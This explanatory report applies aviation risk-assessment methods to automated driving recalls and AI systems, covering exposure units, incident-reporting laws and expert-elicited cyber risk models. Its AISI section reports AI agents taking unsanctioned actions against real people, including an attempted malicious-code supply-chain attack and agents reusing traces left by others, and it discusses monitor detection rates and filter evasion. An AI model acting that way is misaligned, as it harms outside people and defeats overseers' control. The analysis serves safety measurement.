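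The entertainment unit is one of these unclear cases. The wing crack is clearer, at least with respect to chance. The best estimate of its risk is 0.16 weighted events, and the interval based on its three known cracks runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.4, all above the guideline. Only a much lower probability of missing a crack would change the decision.

A simple simulation of the entertainment unit could draw the burn-through rate from a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 1.5, a standard choice after one event, and give equal weight to fire probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 20 and 1 in 4. About 59 percent of the results would be above the guideline, and about 15 percent would be more than ten times the guideline. The board could not work out either percentage from the best estimate of 0.030 alone.

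Change 1 instead recommends a sensitivity study for uncertain risks, particularly if the hazard is severe or the risk is above two-thirds of the guideline. Engineers may skip the study, since only sentences with the word "must" are requirements in the order. The draft handbook advises engineers to vary only one or two inputs. It warns against setting every input to its high value at once and against using deliberately conservative estimates to allow for uncertainty.

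The entertainment unit shows why the FAA worries about this. If every input is set to the upper end of its range in the table above, the model predicts about two crashes in the fleet's remaining life, although the fleet has already flown about half its total expected hours without one. A board that saw only this figure might demand immediate action when a routine repair would probably be enough.

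A sensitivity study is also easy to understand. Board members can see that the decision depends on the fire probability and ask where it came from. In a simulation, the same guess can go unnoticed inside an invented distribution, and the precise percentages may look more reliable than they are. The FAA had one TARAM expert in 2022, so a method that ordinary engineers can apply correctly has advantages.

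But changing only one or two inputs can miss the combined effect of several moderate errors. Suppose the best estimate is 0.008 weighted events, and three inputs could each be 50 percent higher than estimated. Raising any two of them by that much would increase the risk to 0.018, which is still below the guideline, but raising all three would increase it to 0.027, which is above it. An engineer who followed the FAA's advice might not calculate the higher figure, and might not do a study, since 0.008 is below two-thirds of the guideline. A simulation would include the combination of all three errors and show how unlikely it is.

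The committee's approach has another advantage, because fleet risk is an average over what might happen, and multiplying best estimates does not always give that average. If fire probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 20 and 1 in 4 are equally likely, their average is about 1 in 10, about twice the middle value. The expected fleet risk is then 0.062 weighted events instead of 0.030, with no added safety margin. When an input's true value could be many times the best estimate, the high possibilities raise the average more than the low ones reduce it.

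Propagating uncertainty means using low values as well as high ones, so the FAA's objection to conservative estimates doesn't answer the committee, which had not asked for them. For most cases, a sensitivity study is probably enough, because the result will be far from the guideline or one doubtful input will clearly have the largest effect on it. For severe hazards with several doubtful inputs, the FAA should require a simulation and show the board the input ranges along with the result. The extra work is small compared with preparing a directive.

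### Testing past estimates against later events

The most direct way to judge TARAM would be to compare old estimates with what happened afterwards. The National Academies' evaluation did not include such a test, and neither the FAA's order nor its draft handbook reports one. The National Academies considered comparing TARAM results with operating experience "most often infeasible". New designs have little history, dangerous conditions are rare, and engineers have to estimate the risk during a repair program in advance.

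This is true of a single estimate. The model for the entertainment unit predicts about 0.04 crashes over 33 years. If the true figure were ten times as high, the fleet would still have about a 64 percent chance of no crash. The FAA also usually requires a repair, which removes the risk the engineer predicted.

Many estimates together would be easier to test. Suppose FAA engineers had predicted 0.01 crashes during each of 500 repair programs, or five in total. If no crashes occurred, the estimates would almost certainly be too high on average, because the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 percent if the estimates were accurate. Twelve or more crashes would be equally strong evidence that the estimates were too low.

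The FAA could also test the estimates for earlier steps in the causal chain, where events are more common. When a directive requires inspections for a crack, mechanics find out how many airplanes have it, and engineers can compare that number with their model's estimate. The FAA already requires engineers to monitor fleet data after a fix. According to the draft handbook, the FAA's new data platform should eventually let staff search old analyses by airplane model, type of problem or conditional probability, which would make the comparison much easier.

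The 737 MAX is a public case in which later events tested a calculation, and the estimate of pilot response was badly wrong. But people examined that calculation because the airplane had crashed, so this case can't show how accurate TARAM usually is.

Where events are too rare for any comparison, the committee suggested relying on independent review and quality assurance. It also described benchmark exercises, in which a second team analyzes the same system separately. In 2022 the FAA's offices were using two variants of the method, so testing both variants on the same few cases would have been an easy way to find out how much the answer depended on the office. Two teams could still agree on a wrong number, especially if both relied on the same assumption about pilots.

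## Counting exposure and events for AI systems

The engineer in the entertainment-unit example could divide nine short circuits by 8.64 million flight hours because airlines log every hour an airplane flies. A failure rate for an AI system also requires counting both events and the opportunities for them to occur. Automated driving comes closest to having both counts, because companies have to report crashes to a US regulator and the robotaxi operator Waymo publishes how far its cars have driven.

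### Crash reports without mileage

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies named in a standing order to report crashes. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers automated driving systems and Level 2 systems. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all of the driving under at least some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. The company must report certain crashes if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end.

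Companies must report a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needed towing. Companies report less serious crashes of these systems the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle crashed alone or hit something.

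Under NHTSA's rule, a company's duty to report begins when it receives "notice" of a crash, and an unverified complaint or a news report counts as notice. The rule therefore leaves less room than the FAA's for the kind of judgment that kept some MD-11 bearing failures out of the FAA's files.

Companies still can't report crashes they never hear about. Robotaxi operators monitor their own cars closely, but most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some can't transmit crash data. NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with good telemetry may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticizes NHTSA for no longer requiring reports on Level 2 crashes when the only serious consequence was that the car needed towing.

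NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA answered public comments on the order and declined to require reports of mileage or near misses. It called the order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation. The agency expects about 5,400 reportable crashes of automated driving systems a year. If that number doubled, nobody could tell from the reports alone whether the cars had become more dangerous or there were just more of them on the road.

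NHTSA's position is reasonable for finding defects, since one well-described crash can reveal a flaw. But a robotaxi operator already knows its mileage, so reporting it would take very little effort. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would be a good opportunity to require mileage reporting.

### Crash rates per mile

Waymo publishes how many miles its cars have driven without a human driver. Through June 2026, the figures for Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta add up to 271 million miles.

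The company's researchers have also published peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles and sorts crashes into 11 types. Its human crash rates come from police-reported crashes and state figures for miles driven. According to the literature review in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier comparison by Kusano's team, based on 7.1 million miles, found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes.

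Waymo now claims 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95 percent reduction. That implies about three crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. The 95 percent Poisson interval for three events is 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human benchmark is right, the reduction is between about 85 and 99 percent. This is strong evidence of a large difference, although it rests on very few crashes.

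The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Even if Waymo's cars had never been in a fatal crash, 271 million miles would only rule out, at 95 percent confidence, fatal crash rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the average for US roads. The result also applies only to the roads where the cars drive. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because these are all urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

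Researchers who lack mileage data can compare the mix of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does. This method covers every company that files reports but doesn't give crash rates. If one type of crash falls by more than crashes as a whole, its share falls too, but a smaller share doesn't mean that type of crash is less frequent. Suppose a company's cars crashed twice as often as human drivers overall but one and a half times as often at intersections. Intersection crashes would make up a smaller share of the company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, even though its cars were more dangerous at intersections.

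### One collision and 950 Cruise cars

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her as well. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her forward. Cruise explained in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that its collision-detection software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore tried to move out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was.

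Cruise spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and simulating similar collisions. On 26 October it concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. It stopped its driverless fleet and later recalled the software in all 950 vehicles, reporting that 100 percent of them had the defect.

Cruise could extend the finding to all 950 cars because its engineers had traced the movement to a particular piece of software that every car had. The engineers needed the data review and simulations to learn how often the dangerous situation would arise. In TARAM's terms, this was an "always present" condition, like the design error in the 737 MAX, and the event to count was a collision that leaves a person lying in front of the car.

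The filing doesn't give the number of miles Cruise reviewed or collisions it simulated, so outsiders can't check the range. They can compare it roughly with Cruise's record, which was about 5 million driverless miles by then. The chance of at least one event in that distance was 39 percent at a rate of one per 10 million miles and 5 percent at one per 100 million. Having had an event fits the higher rate better, but as with the entertainment unit, an estimate based on the event that prompted the study is likely to be too high.

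If 950 cars each drove 40,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 38 million miles and have between 0.4 and 4 such collisions annually, depending on which end of the range is used.

According to NHTSA's *Investigation* summary, the agency had already opened a case on 16 October, after receiving two reports under its standing order of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise cars moving towards people in crosswalks. It closed the case with the recall. But Cruise's first crash reports to the agency had left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. As with the cracked MD-11 lug in 2007, the regulator knew of the event but lacked the most important fact about it.

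### A software release and 3,067 Waymo cars

Waymo's December 2025 recall began with a rise in events, none of them collisions. Its cars have a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

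Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. In October its engineers investigated an increase in such events and identified the cause. They updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December the company's safety board reviewed the problem, including data on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to recall all 3,067 cars. The police had issued 12 citations.

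Miles are a poor unit of exposure for this defect because a car that drives only at night or during the summer holidays meets hardly any school buses. The natural denominator is the number of encounters with a stopped bus. Waymo's filing included neither that number nor the human rates its board had considered, so outsiders can't tell how common the behavior was, only that it became more common.

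The feature was older than the August release, but Waymo says the behavior appeared only after the change. Millions of earlier miles with the feature therefore provided little evidence about how it would behave once another part of the software changed.

Waymo has since recalled its software for two other driving problems. In April 2026, one empty car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. That same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, which reduced exposure before engineers had a final software fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers the resulting recall of 3,791 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described cars that entered freeway construction zones, six in April and seven on a single day in May.

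| Recall | Events that led to it | Vehicles | What the vehicles had in common | Estimated rate in the filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, post-collision response | 1 collision | 950 | The same collision-detection software | 1 per 10 million to 100 million miles |
| Waymo, school buses | An increase in cars passing stopped buses | 3,067 | Driverless software released from 20 August and before 5 November 2025 | None |
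| Waymo, flooded roads | 1 car entering floodwater | 3,791 | Driverless capability and the operating limits before 20 April 2026 | None |
| Waymo, construction zones | At least 13 cars entering closed areas | 3,871 | Ability to drive on freeways without a driver | None |

In all four filings, the company gave the share of vehicles with the defect as 100 percent. Showing that other copies have the same flaw is easy when the software is identical, but may take months of inspections for an airplane part. Estimating how often the flaw will cause harm is much harder, and three of the four recalls went ahead without a published estimate.

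### Units of exposure for general-purpose models

A general-purpose language model has no obvious equivalent of the mile as a unit of exposure. The same model might answer a medical question, write a poem, or work for hours as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. The best unit depends on how the harm happens.

| Unit | Harms it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
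| Conversations | Dangerous advice, or encouragement of self-harm | A conversation can have two messages or two thousand, and harm may build up over several |
| Tool calls | Deleting data, sending a message or making a payment without permission | Most calls are harmless, so they dilute the rate |
| Agent hours | Drifting beyond the assigned task, or tampering with monitoring during long runs | The rate changes if the model merely works faster |
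| Attempted tasks | Faulty code or other bad results that someone then relies on | Tasks differ greatly in length and in what is at stake |

Developers should count attempted tasks rather than completed ones. An agent that deletes a database will often fail to finish its task, so a count of completed tasks could leave out the worst cases. For tool calls, it makes sense to count only those that could cause the kind of damage in question, much as Waymo would have to count encounters with school buses.

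Suppose an agent takes an hour and 200 tool calls to do a typical task, and causes one serious incident in 10,000 tasks. That is one incident per 10,000 agent hours, or per 2 million tool calls. A new version does the same work in half an hour with 400 calls and causes the same number of incidents per task. Its rate per hour has doubled and its rate per call has halved, although users are as safe as before. A developer who chose the unit after seeing the results could report an improvement, a decline or no change.

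In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The share of users is more useful for judging how many people need help, and the share of messages for judging how often the model has to respond well. Neither is a rate of harm, because a person can show these signs and receive a good answer.

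Some harms need a different denominator. For misuse, the number of malicious attempts matters more than total traffic, but developers can only estimate it because careful attackers hide their purpose. For theft of a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves), months of storage would be a more suitable measure than conversations. When many agents work together, as in some of the incidents of 2026, a thousand agents may count as one trial because the same event can involve all of them.

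### Which copies belong to one fleet

The FAA extends a finding to products "of the same type design". An AI equivalent would need to consider more than whether products use the same model weights, because behavior also depends on the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives the model), the tools the model can use, its permissions, and safeguards such as filters that block certain outputs. Two products with identical weights can therefore pose very different risks.

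A workable rule is to trace what caused the event and define the fleet as every deployment that has all the parts needed to cause it. If a model gives dangerous medical advice because of something it learned in training, the fleet is every product built on those weights, including other companies' products and probably many that use modified versions. If an agent deleted files because a particular tool lacked a confirmation step, the fleet is every agent with that tool, perhaps including agents that run on other models.

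Safeguards usually affect how likely the flaw is to cause harm, so products with different safeguards can belong to the same fleet but need separate conditional probabilities:

expected events = sum over configurations of (exposure × frequency of the flaw × chance that safeguards fail)

Combining configurations can hide a serious risk. Suppose a model handles 9 million tasks as a plain chatbot and 1 million as an agent with access to email, and all ten recorded incidents involve the agent. The combined rate is one incident per million tasks, but the agent's rate is one per 100,000. If customers switch from the chatbot to the agent, the combined rate will rise even though neither product has changed.

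Updates make the definition harder. Developers who release a new version every few weeks would never accumulate much exposure if each version counted as a new design, but treating all versions as one design could let years of safe use hide a new flaw. Miles driven before the software change could have hidden Waymo's school-bus problem in this way. A reasonable compromise is to carry over exposure only for parts of the causal chain that haven't changed, and only after testing whether the new version behaves the same way. The school-bus case suggests being strict about what counts as unchanged, because the change to the prediction software altered how an existing feature behaved.

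Even within one version, a count of tasks can overstate the evidence. If one customer runs the same job a million times without trouble, that shows the job is safe, but it is little evidence about other uses. For models whose weights anyone can download, the developer can't count the tasks at all.

### What developers must report after an incident

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines mainly by how much computation was used to train them. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by loss of control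 of a model or by theft of its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The report must include the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow the California law closely, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The act takes effect in January 2027.

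The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the first report. These range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms, with ten days for a death. Companies that sign the code also agree to describe the chain of events and analyze the root cause. They should include relevant patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses.

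None of these incident reports has to state the model's total conversations, tasks or agent hours. The near-miss data in the European code comes closest to what a risk analyst needs, since near misses are more common than serious harm and can show which step of a causal chain is failing. But without exposure figures, a regulator who received five reports from one developer and one from another could not tell which model had the higher incident rate. NHTSA has the same difficulty with cars, although it can compare Waymo's crash reports with the miles Waymo publishes.

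Developers could fairly easily include exposure in these reports by stating how many tasks the affected configuration has performed since its release and how many of those tasks they monitored. If companies consider these figures commercially sensitive, the regulator could keep them confidential.

### How much exposure a safety claim needs

Large developers have enormous exposure. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. But no major developer appears to publish an estimate of the share of real harmful events its monitoring detects. Companies publish how well their filters and monitors perform on test cases, but those tests include only cases that someone already knew about.

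This share directly affects what a clean record can show. As with flight hours, the 95 percent upper limit after a record without events is about three expected events. For n independent tasks, this gives:

upper limit on the rate per task ≈ 3 ÷ n

To support a claim that harmful events occur in at most one task in 10 million, a developer would therefore need about 30 million comparable tasks without one. If monitoring detects only a share d of events, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × d), and the developer needs more tasks:

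| Claimed maximum rate per task | Tasks needed if monitoring catches every event | If it catches half | If it catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6 million | 30 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 60 million | 300 million |

These figures apply only if monitoring detected no events. A single detected event would raise the requirement in the last row from 30 million tasks to about 47 million, even with perfect monitoring.

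In 2025, OpenAI's users sent 30 million messages about every 17 minutes, so that total is easy to reach for simple conversations. A company whose specialized agent does 100,000 tasks a day would need 300 days to reach it, and might well have replaced the model by then. The company could instead make a weaker claim, or share data with other companies that use the same configuration.

If an automated monitor checked 30 million tasks and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, people would also have to review 30,000 false alarms. Some harm appears only later, for example when a criminal exploits a security hole in code that an agent wrote months earlier. A task with that kind of risk shouldn't count as event-free on the day the agent finishes it.

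Developers can estimate d by planting known harmful cases among ordinary ones without telling the people or systems that monitor them. If the monitors caught all of 50 planted cases, the detection rate for cases of that kind would be at least 94 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Real incidents may be harder to spot than planted ones, especially if an agent is hiding what it does. Developers could also add a second, separate monitor and use the overlap between what the two catch to estimate how many incidents both missed. The overlap between Boeing's and the FAA's reports gave such an estimate for the MD-11 bearings. The estimate will be too low if both monitors tend to miss the same incidents.

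A rate of harm that seems very low per task may still produce many harmful events across the fleet. A system that performed 100 million tasks a day and caused harm in one out of every 10 million would cause ten harmful events daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious each event is.

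## From an AI incident to an estimate of harm

A count of events becomes an amount of harm only with the other factors in the FAA's formula for fleet risk. For an AI agent, the formula would be:

expected harm = tasks × frequency of the condition per task × chance that safeguards fail × chance of damage × average severity

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an incident report with enough detail to try this. In the most serious incident, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack by trying to put malicious code into software that other people use. The table compares this incident with the entertainment unit from the FAA's handbook.

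| Place in the formula | Entertainment unit | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Condition under study | Short circuit | Agent acts against outside people or systems without permission |
| Frequency | 9 in 8.64 million flight hours | 10 in 122 test runs, with safeguards off |
| Exposure | 8.5 million flight hours left to the fleet | Unknown number of comparable tasks |
| Conditional probability | Burn-through, fire and crash: 0.005 | Filters, network controls and human reviewers all fail, and the code then does damage: unknown |
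| Unsafe outcome | Uncontrolled crash | Malicious code damages its users' systems |
| Severity | 68 percent of people aboard die | No record |

An analyst could also treat the model's tendency to act this way as the condition. Every copy has that tendency from the day of release, as every 737 MAX had MCAS, so the analyst would need to know how often the situations that trigger it occur. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks are one such situation. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it appear that no permitted solution existed. But some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed, so tasks that seem impossible can't be the only trigger.

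The safeguards, like the MD-11's two lugs, are probably not independent. An agent that is good at making an attack look harmless may get past both an automated filter and a human reviewer, so multiplying the failure rates from separate tests could greatly understate the risk.

### The rate in AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers an evaluation in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous cyber activity. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour and then reviewed all 122. They found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, across 10 of the runs.

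10 ÷ 122 = 8.2 percent of runs

The binomial method used earlier for the burn-throughs gives a 95 percent interval of 4.0 to 14.6 percent. But the average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
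| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 in every run, the same behavior would have produced about 26 such runs instead of 10. The combined rate therefore depends on AISI's choice of models as much as on how AI agents behave.

Runs are a better unit here than actions, because 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5 and most of those belonged to one sustained line of activity. But the runs were not independent either, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. If only three of the ten runs had started independently, the rate of independent starts would be about 2.5 percent, with an interval of 0.5 to 7 percent. AISI's summary doesn't give the number of independent starts, so the intervals in the table are too narrow by an unknown amount.

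OpenAI objected that the test used "reduced safeguards, under conditions that do not reflect ordinary use", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison found the agents' behavior entirely unsurprising, since AISI had given them internet access and turned off the classifiers. Both have a point, and AISI says its design choices partly enabled the behavior. But a test without safeguards is a sensible way to measure the frequency in the formula, as long as nobody mistakes that frequency for the final risk. The test conditions also don't explain why Mythos 5 acted this way so much more often than the other models.

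### What is missing for deployed systems

Before drawing conclusions about agents in ordinary use, an analyst would need the rate of unsanctioned actions with safeguards on. AISI could measure it by repeating the challenge on a closed network with the classifiers running. It would need about 3,000 runs with no unsanctioned actions to support a claim that the rate is at most one per 1,000 runs. That is roughly 25 times as many runs as AISI did.

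The analyst would also need the exposure, meaning the number of comparable tasks that deployed agents attempt. An agent that sorts invoices without internet access has little opportunity to attack an open-source project, so its tasks shouldn't count. AISI says that the configurations it tested are not commercially available and that there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That is mildly reassuring, but how reassuring depends on what share of such activity anyone would notice.

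The next factor is the chance that an unsanctioned action causes damage. AISI found no harm from these actions. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected a file opened it in a secure environment. With no harm in ten runs, the upper 95 percent limit on the chance of harm per run is 26 percent, and with only three independent cases it would be 63 percent. The FAA's rule for defects that have never occurred would give about 7 percent for ten runs. None of these figures is a good guide to the next attempt because, according to AISI, the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

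An invented example shows how much these gaps matter. Suppose that deployed agents attempt 10,000 comparable tasks a year and would act without permission in 8.2 percent of them if nothing stopped them. Suppose also that safeguards miss between one in 1,000 and one in 10 of these unauthorized actions, and that between 1 and 26 percent of the missed actions do damage. The estimate would then range from one damaging event in about 120 years to 21 a year.

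Finally, the analyst needs to know how severe the damage would be. The FAA has a fatal injury ratio for uncontrolled crashes, based on past accidents, but no comparable record exists for AI agents. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests consulting archives of past harmful events. These would help analysts identify what can go wrong, but the average severity calculated from them would be too high because they leave out harmless events.

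A useful severity record would list every known case of a particular outcome, such as malicious code reaching a public software package, along with the number of systems affected, the cost of repairs and any injuries. It could include attacks by people, since the damage from malicious code depends little on who wrote it. Analysts could start collecting these cases now, without waiting for agents to cause more harm. They would need separate records for deaths and financial losses, or an agreed way to convert one into the other.

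### Copies that fail together

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in another cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says this incident was separate from those in AISI's tests, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026).

Copies of a model can respond to the same situation in the same way, just as a whole fleet of aircraft can have the same defect. But a short circuit in one airplane doesn't cause short circuits in the others, whereas one agent's behavior can influence other agents if they can communicate, as when agents in AISI's tests reused what another had left behind.

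The expected number of events is still correct when failures are connected, because averages add whether or not events are independent. But the same average can describe very different risks. Suppose an agent joins an attack once in 10,000 runs on average. If agents act independently, a group of 1,000 will include 0.1 attackers on average, and nearly all attackers will act alone. If half the group joins whenever one agent does, the average is the same, but about one group in 5,000 will have 500 attackers at once. A maintainer who can stop one agent may not be able to stop 500, so the chance that safeguards fail, and perhaps the severity, depends on how many agents act at once.

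Connected failures also reduce the value of test data. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two agents in a group of n, the group carries about as much information as this many independent agents:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 agents are equivalent to about ten independent trials. A developer who ran 1,000 agents together without an incident and counted them as 1,000 separate trials would greatly overstate the evidence. Running many small groups under different conditions would provide better evidence than running one large group.

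### New versions and attackers who adapt

A fatigue crack grows more dangerous gradually, and engineers can model the change. The risk from an AI agent can jump the day a developer releases a new version. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Its tests of those models had presumably been reassuring, but they were a poor guide to Mythos 5.

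Deliberate misuse adds another difficulty, because attackers look for the weakest safeguard. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of dangerous requests in a test. For a user who tries once, the chance of getting through is 1 percent. For an attacker who makes 300 different attempts, it is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95 percent

if the attempts are independent. The real figure may be lower, because a filter that blocks one version of a request will often block similar ones, and the developer may close the account after a few attempts. But attackers can share what works, after which the 99 percent measured in the test no longer applies to any of them. An analyst therefore needs to estimate how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, and to update the estimate as methods change.

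### Outcomes without an accident history

The worst outcomes that people fear from AI, such as a pandemic started with an AI model's help, have never happened, so an analyst has no past cases from which to calculate their frequency or severity. The FAA's backward check doesn't help much either. If a risk model implied an expected 0.3 such catastrophes so far, there would still be a 74 percent chance of seeing none, so that model would pass the check almost as easily as one that implied 0.0003.

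*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on cyberattacks have decades of data about vulnerabilities and breaches, while experts on biological weapons have to reason about attacks that have not occurred. It therefore recommends including specialists in biological weapons and biodefense, and training them to express their uncertainty accurately.

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem before there had been many accidents. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study that divided a possible reactor disaster into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment, and TARAM's causal chains are a simple form of it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considers the classical method a poor fit for AI without significant adaptation, because it assumes engineers can list in advance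 most of the ways a system may fail. That assumption holds for valves and pumps, but a language model works in open-ended settings, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and its errors may not be visible in its output.

For steps without data, risk analysts ask experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early AI risk models must rely heavily on expert judgment because there are so few precedents, and notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does the same for power plants. The experts give subjective probabilities, which, as *Applications of Risk Science* explains, describe what someone believes given what they know, rather than measured frequencies. The FAA engineer's guess that one burn-through in 20 would start an uncontrollable fire was also a subjective probability, so aviation differs from AI mainly in using fewer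 guesses as inputs.

### A model of AI-assisted ransomware

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. They describe the general procedure in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model has four factors:

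annual loss = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per attack

Their most detailed example concerns criminal groups of about ten people who lock a company's files, steal its data and demand a ransom. The victims are companies with roughly 75 to 250 employees. Without AI, the team estimated:

10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

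The inputs depend on many assumptions. The researchers started with 700 criminal affiliates, assumed that 200 were groups of the right kind, and then reduced that number to ten based on victim size, the type of extortion and how the attackers got in. They considered 1 to 40 groups plausible. Three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400 attacks per group, and the researchers chose 200.

They did check the result against reported ransom payments. At these rates the ten groups would collect about $20 million in ransoms a year. If every criminal in the business earned as much, the total would be about $600 million, compared with a reported $813 million worldwide in 2024. The model passes this test, which resembles the FAA's backward check. The test is fairly weak, however, because errors in the factors could cancel out.

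To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked how each factor would change if criminals had a model that could solve certain benchmark tasks, meaning standard test problems in hacking. Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, answered for the ransomware case. They gave a best guess, a high and a low value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their reasoning and answered again. This is a version of the Delphi method. An expert needed to give about 50 estimates for this one model, so the researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five different experts. A Monte Carlo simulation of the language model's answers gave these annual losses:

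| AI available to the criminals | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the highest value is about 200 times the lowest. The spread for the FAA's entertainment unit was similar, so spread alone is no reason to dismiss the model. The most likely loss is almost the same as the estimate without AI, but it summarizes the distribution poorly because rare large losses raise the average well above it.

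The human experts expected AI to increase losses much more than the language model did, in some cases by over ten times as much. Their estimates of the chance that each step of an attack would succeed differed from the model's by at most 6 percent on average, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The published range comes from only one of the two panels, so it leaves out a large part of the uncertainty.

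Neither panel was entirely reliable. One human expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for criminals without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. The language model sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, although the instructions said that this AI could do everything the weaker one could. In two of the nine scenarios, its estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 had reduced the total risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to simulated experts who predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the original data justified.

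### Objections and replies

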